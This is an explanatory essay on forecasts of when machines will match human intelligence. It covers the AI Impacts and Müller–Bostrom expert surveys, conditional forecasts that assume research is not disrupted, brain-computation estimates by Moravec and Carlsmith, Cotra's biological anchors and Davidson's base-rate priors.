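# When machines will match human minds: the forecasts and their dependence on avoiding catastrophe

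## What is forecast and what a forecast assumes

Forecasts of human-level machine intelligence are estimates of when machines will match people at every kind of cognitive work. Researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters have published them since 1950, and their estimates still differ by decades. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), reports that "if science continues undisrupted", unaided machines have a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every possible task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

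The opening clause of that forecast matters as much as the dates. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so they did not estimate the chance that a war, a pandemic or a ban would stop the work before 2047. Reading the result as "such machines will exist in 2047" ignores this assumption and also misreads the percentage.

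### The targets

The forecast is for the arrival of *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which the survey defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore any part of a task for which being human is the qualification, such as sitting on a jury. The survey asked other respondents about *full automation of labor* (FAOL), the point when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

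One task from the survey and the nearest occupation, AI researcher, show why the dates can differ. Respondents expected machines to manage the task first. Given a one-sentence description of a research question in machine learning, the machine must run a study that bears on the question and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with no further human input. A machine could do this years before it could take over the job, because a researcher also decides which questions deserve a study, notices when a colleague's result looks wrong, trains students and is responsible for the budget. The job can be automated only when the hardest of these duties can. The criteria also differ. The task counts as feasible once one of the richest laboratories could build, within a year, a system that produces an acceptable paper, whereas the occupation counts only once machines do it better than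 people and for less money.

That reasoning works for a single task and a single job, but not for all tasks and all jobs. If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do all the tasks can do all the occupations, and the two dates should be close together. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for FAOL was 2116, 69 years after the one for HLMI. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports dates of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL from a newer round, for which AI Impacts collected answers in December 2024. Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the gap.

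HLMI has a weaker meaning too. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who ran an earlier survey, used the term for a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition has "most" where the later one has "every", and no condition on cost. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed such forecasts in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned the phrase into numbers and then showed how the numbers would change with the forecaster's purpose:

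| Purpose | Occupations | Worker to match | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reading of Müller and Bostrom | 95% of those in the US labor statistics | median | 6 months or less | up to 10,000 times the worker's |
| Effects on the job market | 70% | median | 12 months | the same as the worker's |
| Loss of control over AI | a chosen few, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation | 90th percentile | 1 month | any |

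Each row could have its own date, and it isn't obvious which would come first. A machine that does 95% of jobs at ruinous expense would pass the general test but fail the job-market one. Muehlhauser complained that published forecasts rarely define their target this precisely, which makes them hard to combine. Definitions of this sort judge a machine by its weakest skill. He thought a machine would probably be vastly superhuman at many occupations by the time it reached human level at the last one on the list.

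Forecast dates are much earlier when the bar is lower. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. They project that, if recent trends persist, models will complete most such tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030. This is consistent with a median of 2047 for HLMI, because the tasks involve only text and success means work of "minimally sufficient quality", while HLMI requires machines to do everything better and more cheaply than people.

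*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is the loosest of the common terms. The core idea is a system that performs most or all cognitive work at human level, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and related terms. The report's own definition, which is close to the one in OpenAI's charter, requires a system to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another compares machines with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, and on that scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A third requires a system that can form and pursue complex goals of its own. A system that could do most economically valuable work as well as people, but had no goals beyond its instructions, would meet the report's definition but not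 the third.

*Superintelligence* is a machine that far exceeds the best humans in practically all cognitive work, which is a higher bar than any of these. AI Impacts asked respondents to suppose that HLMI exists, and then to give the chance that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would follow within two years, or within thirty. Under the question's wording, vastly cheaper machines count as vastly better, so a merely competent machine that cost a thousandth of a human's wage would qualify, though few people would call it superintelligent.

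### Feasibility and deployment

Both of the survey's definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." A capability is feasible when somebody could build a machine that has it, even if hospitals don't buy the machine, regulators don't license it or customers don't trust it. Adoption may take much longer.

Sarma and colleagues divide the path to AGI and its effects into stages. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, widely used products and workflows incorporate it. Later still, the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure. Productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged the adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, although opening an account is far easier than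 rebuilding a factory around a new source of power. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

FAOL requires machines to be capable of doing every job but not to be deployed in them, so the definition could be met while people still did most jobs. In a text that language models largely drafted under human review, Sarma and colleagues wrongly describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well. Its only economic element is the phrase "more cheaply", which is also in the definition of HLMI.

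### Reading a distribution of dates

A complete forecast is a probability distribution over dates. Let *T* be the year in which the event happens. For each year *t*, the forecast gives the probability *F(t)* that *T* is no later than *t*. *F(t)* never falls as *t* increases, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041.

Forecasters usually publish a few points on this curve. Müller and Bostrom put their question to the hundred most-cited living AI scientists, among others, and Muehlhauser gives the median answers from that group: 2024 for a 10% probability of their version of HLMI, 2050 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. The 10% point means that the forecaster sees a one in ten chance of arrival by 2024. The forecast did not fail when 2024 ended without such a machine, because it gave that outcome a 90% probability. The 90% point leaves a one in ten chance that the machine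 arrives after 2070 or never.

The 50% point is the median date, which divides the probability in half but doesn't show how likely any particular year is. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) puts the 20% point of the 2023 survey's curve at 2031, the median at 2047 and the 80% point at 2110. The cumulative probability therefore rises by about 2.5 percentage points a year up to 2031, just under 2 points a year from then to 2047, and about half a point a year after that. A forecaster who held these views would give 2047 itself a chance of one or two in a hundred, and would consider each year before 2031 more likely. The median falls where it does because the curve has a long tail, with about four times as many years between the median and the 80% point as between the 20% point and the median.

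A group's curve also combines each person's own uncertainty with disagreement between people. Adamczewski pooled the answers on tasks and occupations and found that the middle half of the experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. The pooled curve may therefore describe a view that hardly any respondent holds. He advises against reducing the survey to its median year and prefers to give two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

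Some distributions have no median date. If a forecaster sees a 60% chance that the event never happens, the cumulative probability levels off at 40% and never reaches 50%. This is unusual when the question tells forecasters to assume that research continues, but it becomes a realistic possibility when they have to allow for research ending.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

Suppose a town is building a bridge, and the engineers give it a 50% chance of opening by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2033, provided the council keeps paying. This is a conditional forecast, a probability that holds only if a stated assumption is true. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a new council will cancel the project for good next year. The unconditional chance that the bridge opens is then 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, by 2030 and 0.8 × 90%, or 72%, by 2033. The median opening date moves from 2030 to between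 2030 and 2033. The probability never rises above 80%, however long the town waits.

Both sets of numbers are correct. A contractor who wants to know how fast the work can go needs the conditional forecast, while a shopkeeper deciding whether to open on the far bank needs the unconditional one. If the council cancels, the engineers were not wrong, because the case they described never arose.

The 2047 date is a forecast of the engineers' kind, because the HLMI question told respondents to assume undisrupted science. The 2116 date is harder to classify. The FAOL question lacked that instruction, so respondents may or may not have allowed for wars and collapses. Grace and colleagues mention this difference as one possible source of the gap between the two dates, but it can hardly be the main one. The FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051, by which time the HLMI curve has passed 50%. If both questions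 describe the same event, and a disruption rules that event out, respondents would have to put the chance of a disruption by mid-century at about 60% or more. That would be very pessimistic for a group in which 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. The missing instruction does affect Adamczewski's pooled figures, which combine answers given under the assumption with answers given without it. He notes the difference in wording, but the summary sentences he recommends do not mention the condition.

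Other forecasts make different assumptions. The projection by Mertens and colleagues holds only if recent growth in capability continues. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and improvement will continue, but note that a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation could interrupt them. A survey respondent who assumes undisrupted science should still allow for a plateau, because it is part of the ordinary uncertainty about how hard the problem is. The assumption that no catastrophe stops or seriously disrupts research can be called a *survival condition*. It covers disruptions from outside the research itself.

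A disaster can end research for good, through human extinction or a collapse from which industrial society never recovers. The risk of such a disaster lowers the probability that machines will match human minds by any later date, and it lowers the maximum that this probability can ever reach.

A lesser disaster would delay the research. A large war might destroy chip factories, or a pandemic might scatter research groups and drain their budgets, and work would resume some years later. A ten-year interruption that began soon would shift the whole curve later, moving a median of 2047 to about 2057, but the chance of eventual arrival could stay the same.

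People can also decide to stop developing AI. Muehlhauser listed a "disinclination to proceed with AI development", perhaps because of widely held fears about safety, alongside societal collapse among the disruptions that could upset a forecast. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the word *defeaters* for anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, and a deliberate halt can be one of these. A halt might be permanent or last only until the next change of government. The chance of an asteroid strike does not depend on how AI research is going, but the case for a halt is likely to look stronger as human-level AI gets closer, so a forecast can't treat the probability of a halt and the expected date of arrival as independent.

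## Estimates from the brain's computing power and from base rates

Forecasters have used two methods to predict human-level machine intelligence without measuring what AI systems can do. In one, they estimate how much computation a brain performs and when a machine that performs as much will be affordable. In the other, they treat AI as one ambitious research project among many and ask how often such projects succeed. Forecasters relied on these methods most before about 2022, when there was little AI performance to extrapolate from. They have since turned mostly to other evidence, though some current models still use the brain comparison.

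### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so the retina's work costs

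1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions a second.

Matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second, then the usual measure of computer speed). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. If it computes as densely as the retina, matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec checked his brain estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined positions at a rate that would take a general-purpose computer about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, in which case the closeness of their match fits the estimate. This is weak support, since nobody had independently measured what fraction of his brainpower Kasparov could apply.

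The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec saw no reason to use one to imitate a single person. He focused on when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000. AI programs of the day typically ran on about 500 MIPS, so the gap was a factor of 200,000, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. Yearly doublings would close the gap around 2016, doublings every 18 months around 2024, and doublings every two years around 2033. Moravec settled on the 2020s, but Muehlhauser reports that by 2009 Moravec thought the $1,000 machine was still 20 to 30 years away.

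Because hardware improves exponentially, a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes the forecast date only a little. If matching the brain takes a hundred times more computation than Moravec thought, the hardware arrives six or seven doublings later, a delay of seven to ten years at the faster rates. An error in the doubling time changes the date more.

The more serious objection is that faster hardware does not by itself provide the software. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that Moravec had drawn his evidence from chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought processing speed limited progress there, and had chosen problems where the obstacle was how much a program knew. Progress on those problems need not follow the price of computers. Moravec replied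 that the pioneers had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought, when most intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge. He attributed the slow progress so far to a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI programs kept running on about 1 MIPS because research groups multiplied and bought cheaper machines.

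When Hanson pressed him, Moravec wrote down a small model. A thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and each use a $100,000 computer with 100 MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. Their machines reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the funder dismisses all but ten researchers and spends the savings on bigger computers, the remaining ten have enough computing power in year 14. Moravec did not believe that ten people could make the necessary discoveries by then, because trial and error takes many people. The hardware date in his model is therefore only the earliest possible date, and forecasters must still estimate how long the discoveries will take.

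In the same exchange, Anders Sandberg questioned using the retina to estimate the brain's computing power, because the retina is a thin, highly optimized sheet and the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also preferred to scale by number of neurons instead of volume, which he thought would make the estimate 10 to 100 times higher. But his own figures give the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would lower the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. His separate rough count of signals in the cortex gave a higher estimate of 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's. Moravec defended scaling by volume, arguing that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one, so the number of neurons is a poor guide to computing power. He granted that the retina is not typical and that his estimate could be too high or too low.

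### Kurzweil, brain emulation and Carlsmith's range

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made this kind of argument famous. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He expected what he calls the singularity, when machine intelligence would far exceed all human intelligence, in 2045. He also devoted a chapter to the software problem, looking to the study of the brain for the missing methods.

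*Whole brain emulation* would in principle avoid the need to invent the software. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) describes scanning a brain in fine detail, turning the scan into a model of its cells and connections, and running the model on a computer. The computing power needed depends on how much of the biology the model includes. A model in which neurons merely send pulses to each other would need about 10¹⁸ operations a second, and one that tracks the electrical behavior inside each neuron about 10²². AI Impacts used estimates from participants in a workshop on emulation to work out when such a machine could compete with a person who earns $100 an hour. According to Muehlhauser, the result was 2027, 2043 or 2055, depending on the assumptions.

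Those dates concern the cost of running an emulation, which may be easier than learning enough about the brain to build one. The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith noted in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of conditions. Researchers did not know enough about what each cell does, which was apparently a bigger obstacle than computing power.

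Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and made the most careful of these estimates of the brain's computing power. He relied mainly on a count of signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce one signal's effects, including those on learning, the low figures multiply to 10¹³ operations a second and the high ones to 10¹⁷. Moravec's and Kurzweil's numbers both fall within that range, although Carlsmith gave the retina method less weight, for much the same reasons as Sandberg. He thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, and put the chance that the brain's work requires more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

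He gave reasons why the range might be too low or too high. One research group needed a seven-layer artificial network to predict the output of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. If every neuron in the brain required a network like that, the total would be about 2 × 10²¹ operations a second. But the count could also be far too high. Someone who applied the same method to a modern graphics chip without understanding it, and counted one operation per transistor per clock tick, would estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, when the chip actually performs about 10¹⁴.

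That chip, the V100, cost around $10,000 in 2020, so hardware within Carlsmith's range was already on sale. He warned against concluding from this that human-level AI was close. In machine learning, a capable system must be trained before a computer can run it. An image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more.

### Cotra's biological anchors

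In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI) by estimating when a project could afford the computation to train it. In her model, TAI is a system whose many copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition is based on effects, her dates are not strictly comparable with dates for HLMI or AGI.

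The first step is to estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount is enough, and then had to decide what counts as training a brain. A visual guide to her draft by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing for AI, sets out her six answers, with the median cost and the weight she gave each one:

| Anchor | What sets the cost of training | Median number of operations | Weight |
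|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that needs 1 second to 17 minutes of experience per lesson | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with the brain's speed and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with 17 minutes to 12 days per lesson | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
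| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with 12 days to 32 years per lesson | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode. The total of 10⁴¹ operations works out to a few thousand per second for each animal over roughly 600 million years.

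The neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight. Cotra assumed that for each second of experience, the system would perform about as many operations as the brain does in a second. For text, a second of experience is the three or four words that a person reads in that time. The total computation for training is this number of operations multiplied by the seconds of experience that training requires. Training requires more experience if the network has more parameters, which are its adjustable values, or a longer *effective horizon*, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the system better or worse. A system that judges whether a sentence is true can learn something from each sentence, while one that manages a company might have to wait months to find out whether a decision was good. Cotra called the horizon the largest source of uncertainty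 in her model. In the table, each step to a longer horizon raises the median computation about three hundredfold.

The second step is to project when someone could afford the required computation, which Cotra did using three trends. Better algorithms halve the computation a task requires every two to three years, down to a floor that differs between anchors. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the richest country. She then computed the probability for each year that the affordable computation exceeds the required computation. The probability was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median date was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

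The projection does not account for the possibility of a war, a pandemic or a ban. Epoch AI counts such outside events among its omissions. Cotra thought her probabilities for early dates were too high because of unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation. She thought her probabilities for late dates were too low because researchers would probably have found alternatives to scaling up 2020 methods by then. Her median, like the AI Impacts survey's date of 2047, is therefore conditional on research continuing.

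### What happened to the 2052 median

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compared her assumptions with events and traced most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient a year, but Epoch later put the figure at about 200%. Her assumptions about spending and the price of computation were close.

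Cotra's source was a study of image recognition. By 2019 the best program needed 44 times less computation than a 2012 program to achieve the same accuracy. The computation needed had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, because nobody could optimize for it directly, as the researchers had for a narrow benchmark. Later work showed that the measured rate depends heavily on the task, and that progress was faster at the frontier of AI than on this old and easy test. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

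Together, Cotra's assumptions had *effective compute* (computation multiplied by the efficiency with which algorithms use it) growing by a factor of about 3.6 a year. The actual factor was about 10.7. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴, between eleven and twelve powers of ten higher. Effective compute would close that gap in about 21 years, in 2041, if it grew by a constant factor of 3.6 a year, and in about 11 years, in 2031, if the factor were 10.7. Cotra's median was later than 2041 partly because she expected prices and spending to level off.

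By comparison, the anchors hardly mattered. The very high and very low ones roughly cancelled out, and Astral Codex Ten reports that removing every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimate. The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist had similarly argued that the elaborate model depended mainly on the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and he noted in passing that little research supported the figure for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn objected that Cotra had entered the rates of progress as fixed numbers instead of ranges, which made the final distribution too narrow. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

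Other critics rejected the comparison with biology altogether, arguing that evolution is a poor guide to engineering. Knowing how many generations it took to produce a bird would not have helped the designers of the first aircraft. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2021 that biological quantities cannot show how much computation engineers will need, and that some new approach would make the calculation irrelevant before the date it predicted. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* records that he gave even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

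Cotra's side replied that the method sets rough limits. Training one enormous model is a brute-force route to AI, so the date at which it becomes affordable is roughly the latest date for AI's arrival, and a cleverer approach would only bring that date forward. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, defended the method on his blog Cold Takes as the best available way to make a best guess, and wrote a follow-up for skeptics on "bounding, not pinpointing". He thought that even if many of the details are wrong, growth at anything like these rates would let developers afford even some of the extreme amounts in the table this century. This answers the complaint about evolution fairly well, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether to expect AI in 2030 or 2050. According to Alexander, no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind had appeared by 2026. Yudkowsky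 was still closer on the date, because the existing approach improved faster than Cotra had assumed.

### The lifetime anchor and real training runs

Of the six anchors only the lifetime anchor is low enough for existing systems to test. Its starting point is simple. A person reaches the age of 32 after about 10⁹ seconds. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the brain has by then performed

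10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

If machines learned as efficiently as people do, a training run equal to a human lifetime of brain computation, about 10²⁴ operations, could produce an adult's abilities. Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or five hundred lifetimes. Neither model had an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution, so one lifetime of computation was not enough with the methods of the time.

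Cotra raised the median to 10²⁸, ten thousand times the plain product, and gave the anchor only 5% of the weight. She did so because human designs are usually much less efficient than natural ones, and because a requirement as low as the plain product would have made it quite likely that a training run on the scale of AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft, could already produce transformative AI.

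Whether Grok 4 exceeded the adjusted anchor depends on how quickly algorithms are assumed to have improved, because 10²⁸ is the requirement with 2020 methods. This rate of improvement is the input that Cotra got most wrong. Cotra assumed that for this anchor the requirement would halve every three and a half years and fall by no more than a factor of about 100. At that rate, it would have been about 4 × 10²⁷ by 2025, and Grok 4 used roughly a seventh of that. If algorithms instead became three times as efficient every year, the requirement would have fallen to Cotra's floor of 10²⁶ by 2025, and Grok 4 used five times that amount.

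If a training run clearly exceeded the lifetime anchor without matching human abilities, that would be evidence against the anchor, but it would barely affect the rest of the model. The medium-horizon anchor is 60 million times larger than the Grok 4 run, before adjusting for algorithmic progress. A count of operations also can't show why a large run fell short. The system may have had the wrong training data or design, or its users may not yet have made full use of its abilities.

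Current models use Cotra's arithmetic with different inputs. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a term for AI systems that speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. Sarma and colleagues report that compute-centric models now have central estimates in the 2030s. They also want outsiders to test these models as severely as climate and economic models are tested, which seems reasonable given how much one neglected input affected the 2052 date.

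### Base rates

Before he worked on that model, Davidson had asked how much one could say about AGI while ignoring nearly everything known about AI. His report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), starts from a rule of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has been tried *n* times and has always failed, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. A forecaster who applied it when AI research began, counting each year as one attempt, would have put the probability of AGI within a year at 50%.

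Davidson replaced the one half with a smaller number based on how often comparable things had happened, such as inventions that transformed work and society, or proofs of famous mathematical conjectures. Counting each year of research as one trial, he arrived at a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. Besides this estimate and the number of failures, the calculation uses no information about the world, which is why it is called "semi-informative".

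A forecaster with this starting point behaves like someone who has already seen one success in 300 attempts. After *n* further failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + *n*). This is a *hazard rate*, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before, and it falls slowly as the failures add up. The chance that the next year fails too is (299 + *n*)/(300 + *n*). For the year after that it is (300 + *n*)/(301 + *n*), and so on. To find the chance that *m* years in a row all fail, one multiplies these fractions. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (299 + *n*)/(299 + *n* + *m*). The chance of at least one success in *m* years is therefore

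*m*/(299 + *n* + *m*).

AI research is usually dated from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 it had seen 70 years of failure. For the next 20 years, the formula gives a probability of 20/389, or about 5%. The probability doesn't reach 50% until *m* equals 369, which puts the median date in 2395.

The first-year chance makes the largest difference. A chance of 1 in 100 gives a 20-year probability of 11%, and 1 in 1,000 gives 2%. The start date matters much less. Someone who thinks that serious attempts began with the success of deep learning in 2012 counts only 14 failures, which raises the probability from 5% to 6%. Under Laplace's original rule the same change would have raised it from 22% to 57%, because a forecaster who starts with an even chance lowers their estimate a lot after each early failure, while one who starts at 1 in 300 already expected those failures.

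The definition of a trial matters more than the start date. Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1966, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. A trial could instead be defined as one seventieth of all the research done so far. If the next 20 years bring as much research as everything up to now, they contain 70 trials instead of 20, and the probability is 70/439, or 16%. Davidson chose the figure of 1 in 300 for years, so it would need a new justification here, but the example shows that counting research effort raises the probability when research is accelerating. He considered trials defined by researchers' work and by computation, and his overall estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

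Under this definition, a year in which research stops, for example because war has closed the laboratories, contains no attempt. If that happened for ten of the next 20 years, the 5% would fall to less than 3%. The calendar version of the formula therefore implicitly includes the survival condition.

An obvious objection is that a base rate ignores visible progress. The formula counts 2025 as one more failure, however much AI systems improved that year. Davidson agreed, and had left such evidence out on purpose because he meant the result as a starting point for forecasters to revise in light of everything else. The revision can easily outweigh the starting point. Suppose that the progress of recent years is ten times more likely in a world where AGI arrives within 20 years than in one where it doesn't. A starting probability of 5% then becomes 35%, and the main dispute is over whether ten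 is the right factor.

Forecasters now focus on that part of the problem, for instance by tracking the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Sarma and colleagues' review of forecasting methods has separate headings for expert surveys, prediction markets, compute-centric models and the extrapolation of measured trends, but none for base rates.

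## Surveys of AI researchers, expert panels and forecasting platforms

Surveys ask AI researchers for dates, and so draw on knowledge of the field that a base rate leaves out almost entirely. To get a single year from the replies, someone must decide whom to ask, how to word the question and how to combine answers that differ by centuries. Each of these decisions can move the year by a decade or more.

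### Müller and Bostrom's poll

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a short online questionnaire that they had sent to 549 people between November 2012 and May 2013. They received 170 replies, a response rate of 31%. HLMI had its weaker meaning here, covering only most human professions. Respondents had to assume that science would continue undisrupted, and then pick the years by which they would see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability that HLMI existed. They could choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". The median answers were:

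| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
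| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

People from the AGI conferences did much to bring the overall median down to 2040. They made up a fifth of those invited but 42% of those who replied, probably because Müller and Bostrom hosted the meetings and announced the poll there. They also thought the field should return to general intelligence as a goal, so their optimism is unsurprising. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050, and Müller and Bostrom sensibly summarised the overall result as "around 2040-2050".

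The 90% date of 2075 is too early for a different reason. Müller and Bostrom calculated it without the 28 people who ticked "never". If they had counted "never" as later than any year, the median would have moved from the middle of the list of years to about 60% of the way up. Only seven people ticked "never" for the 50% date, so leaving them out matters much less there. The mean for the 50% date was 2081, four decades after the median, because a few people gave very distant years while nobody could answer earlier than 2012.

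Some respondents may have filled in the form in a hurry. Asked at the start which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, about 18% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only 4% went on to say that the probability of HLMI would never reach 50%.

Earlier polls were smaller or asked a different question. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 123 people voted on the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence; 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants in a 2011 conference a question much like the later one, with the condition "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". The median of the 35 answers was 2050.

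### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts chose its respondents by where they had published, using two large machine-learning conferences in 2016 and 2022 and six venues from 2023. Like Müller and Bostrom, it asked respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted, but it used the stricter definition of HLMI.

| Answers collected | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL |
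|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The two dates from the 2022 survey describe the same result. AI Impacts' first announcement, *2022 ai expert survey results*, put HLMI 37 years away, in 2059, while Grace and colleagues give 2060.

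The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved for six years, then became 13 years earlier in little more than one. The larger sample in 2023 doesn't explain the change, because researchers published in the four added venues gave much the same answers as those published in the original two. ChatGPT was released between the two rounds and plausibly changed people's minds.

Their expectations for particular tasks changed far less. AI Impacts asked about 32 narrower tasks in both rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. On average, the 50% dates for these tasks moved one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Of 18 tasks that AI Impacts had already asked about in 2016, 15 had moved later since then. These results don't strictly contradict the 13-year drop, because respondents expected most of the narrower tasks within ten years, while HLMI requires even the hardest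 task to be achieved. But if researchers had learned something specific about the obstacles, the dates for some of the narrower tasks would probably have moved more, so the drop looks more like a change in their general outlook.

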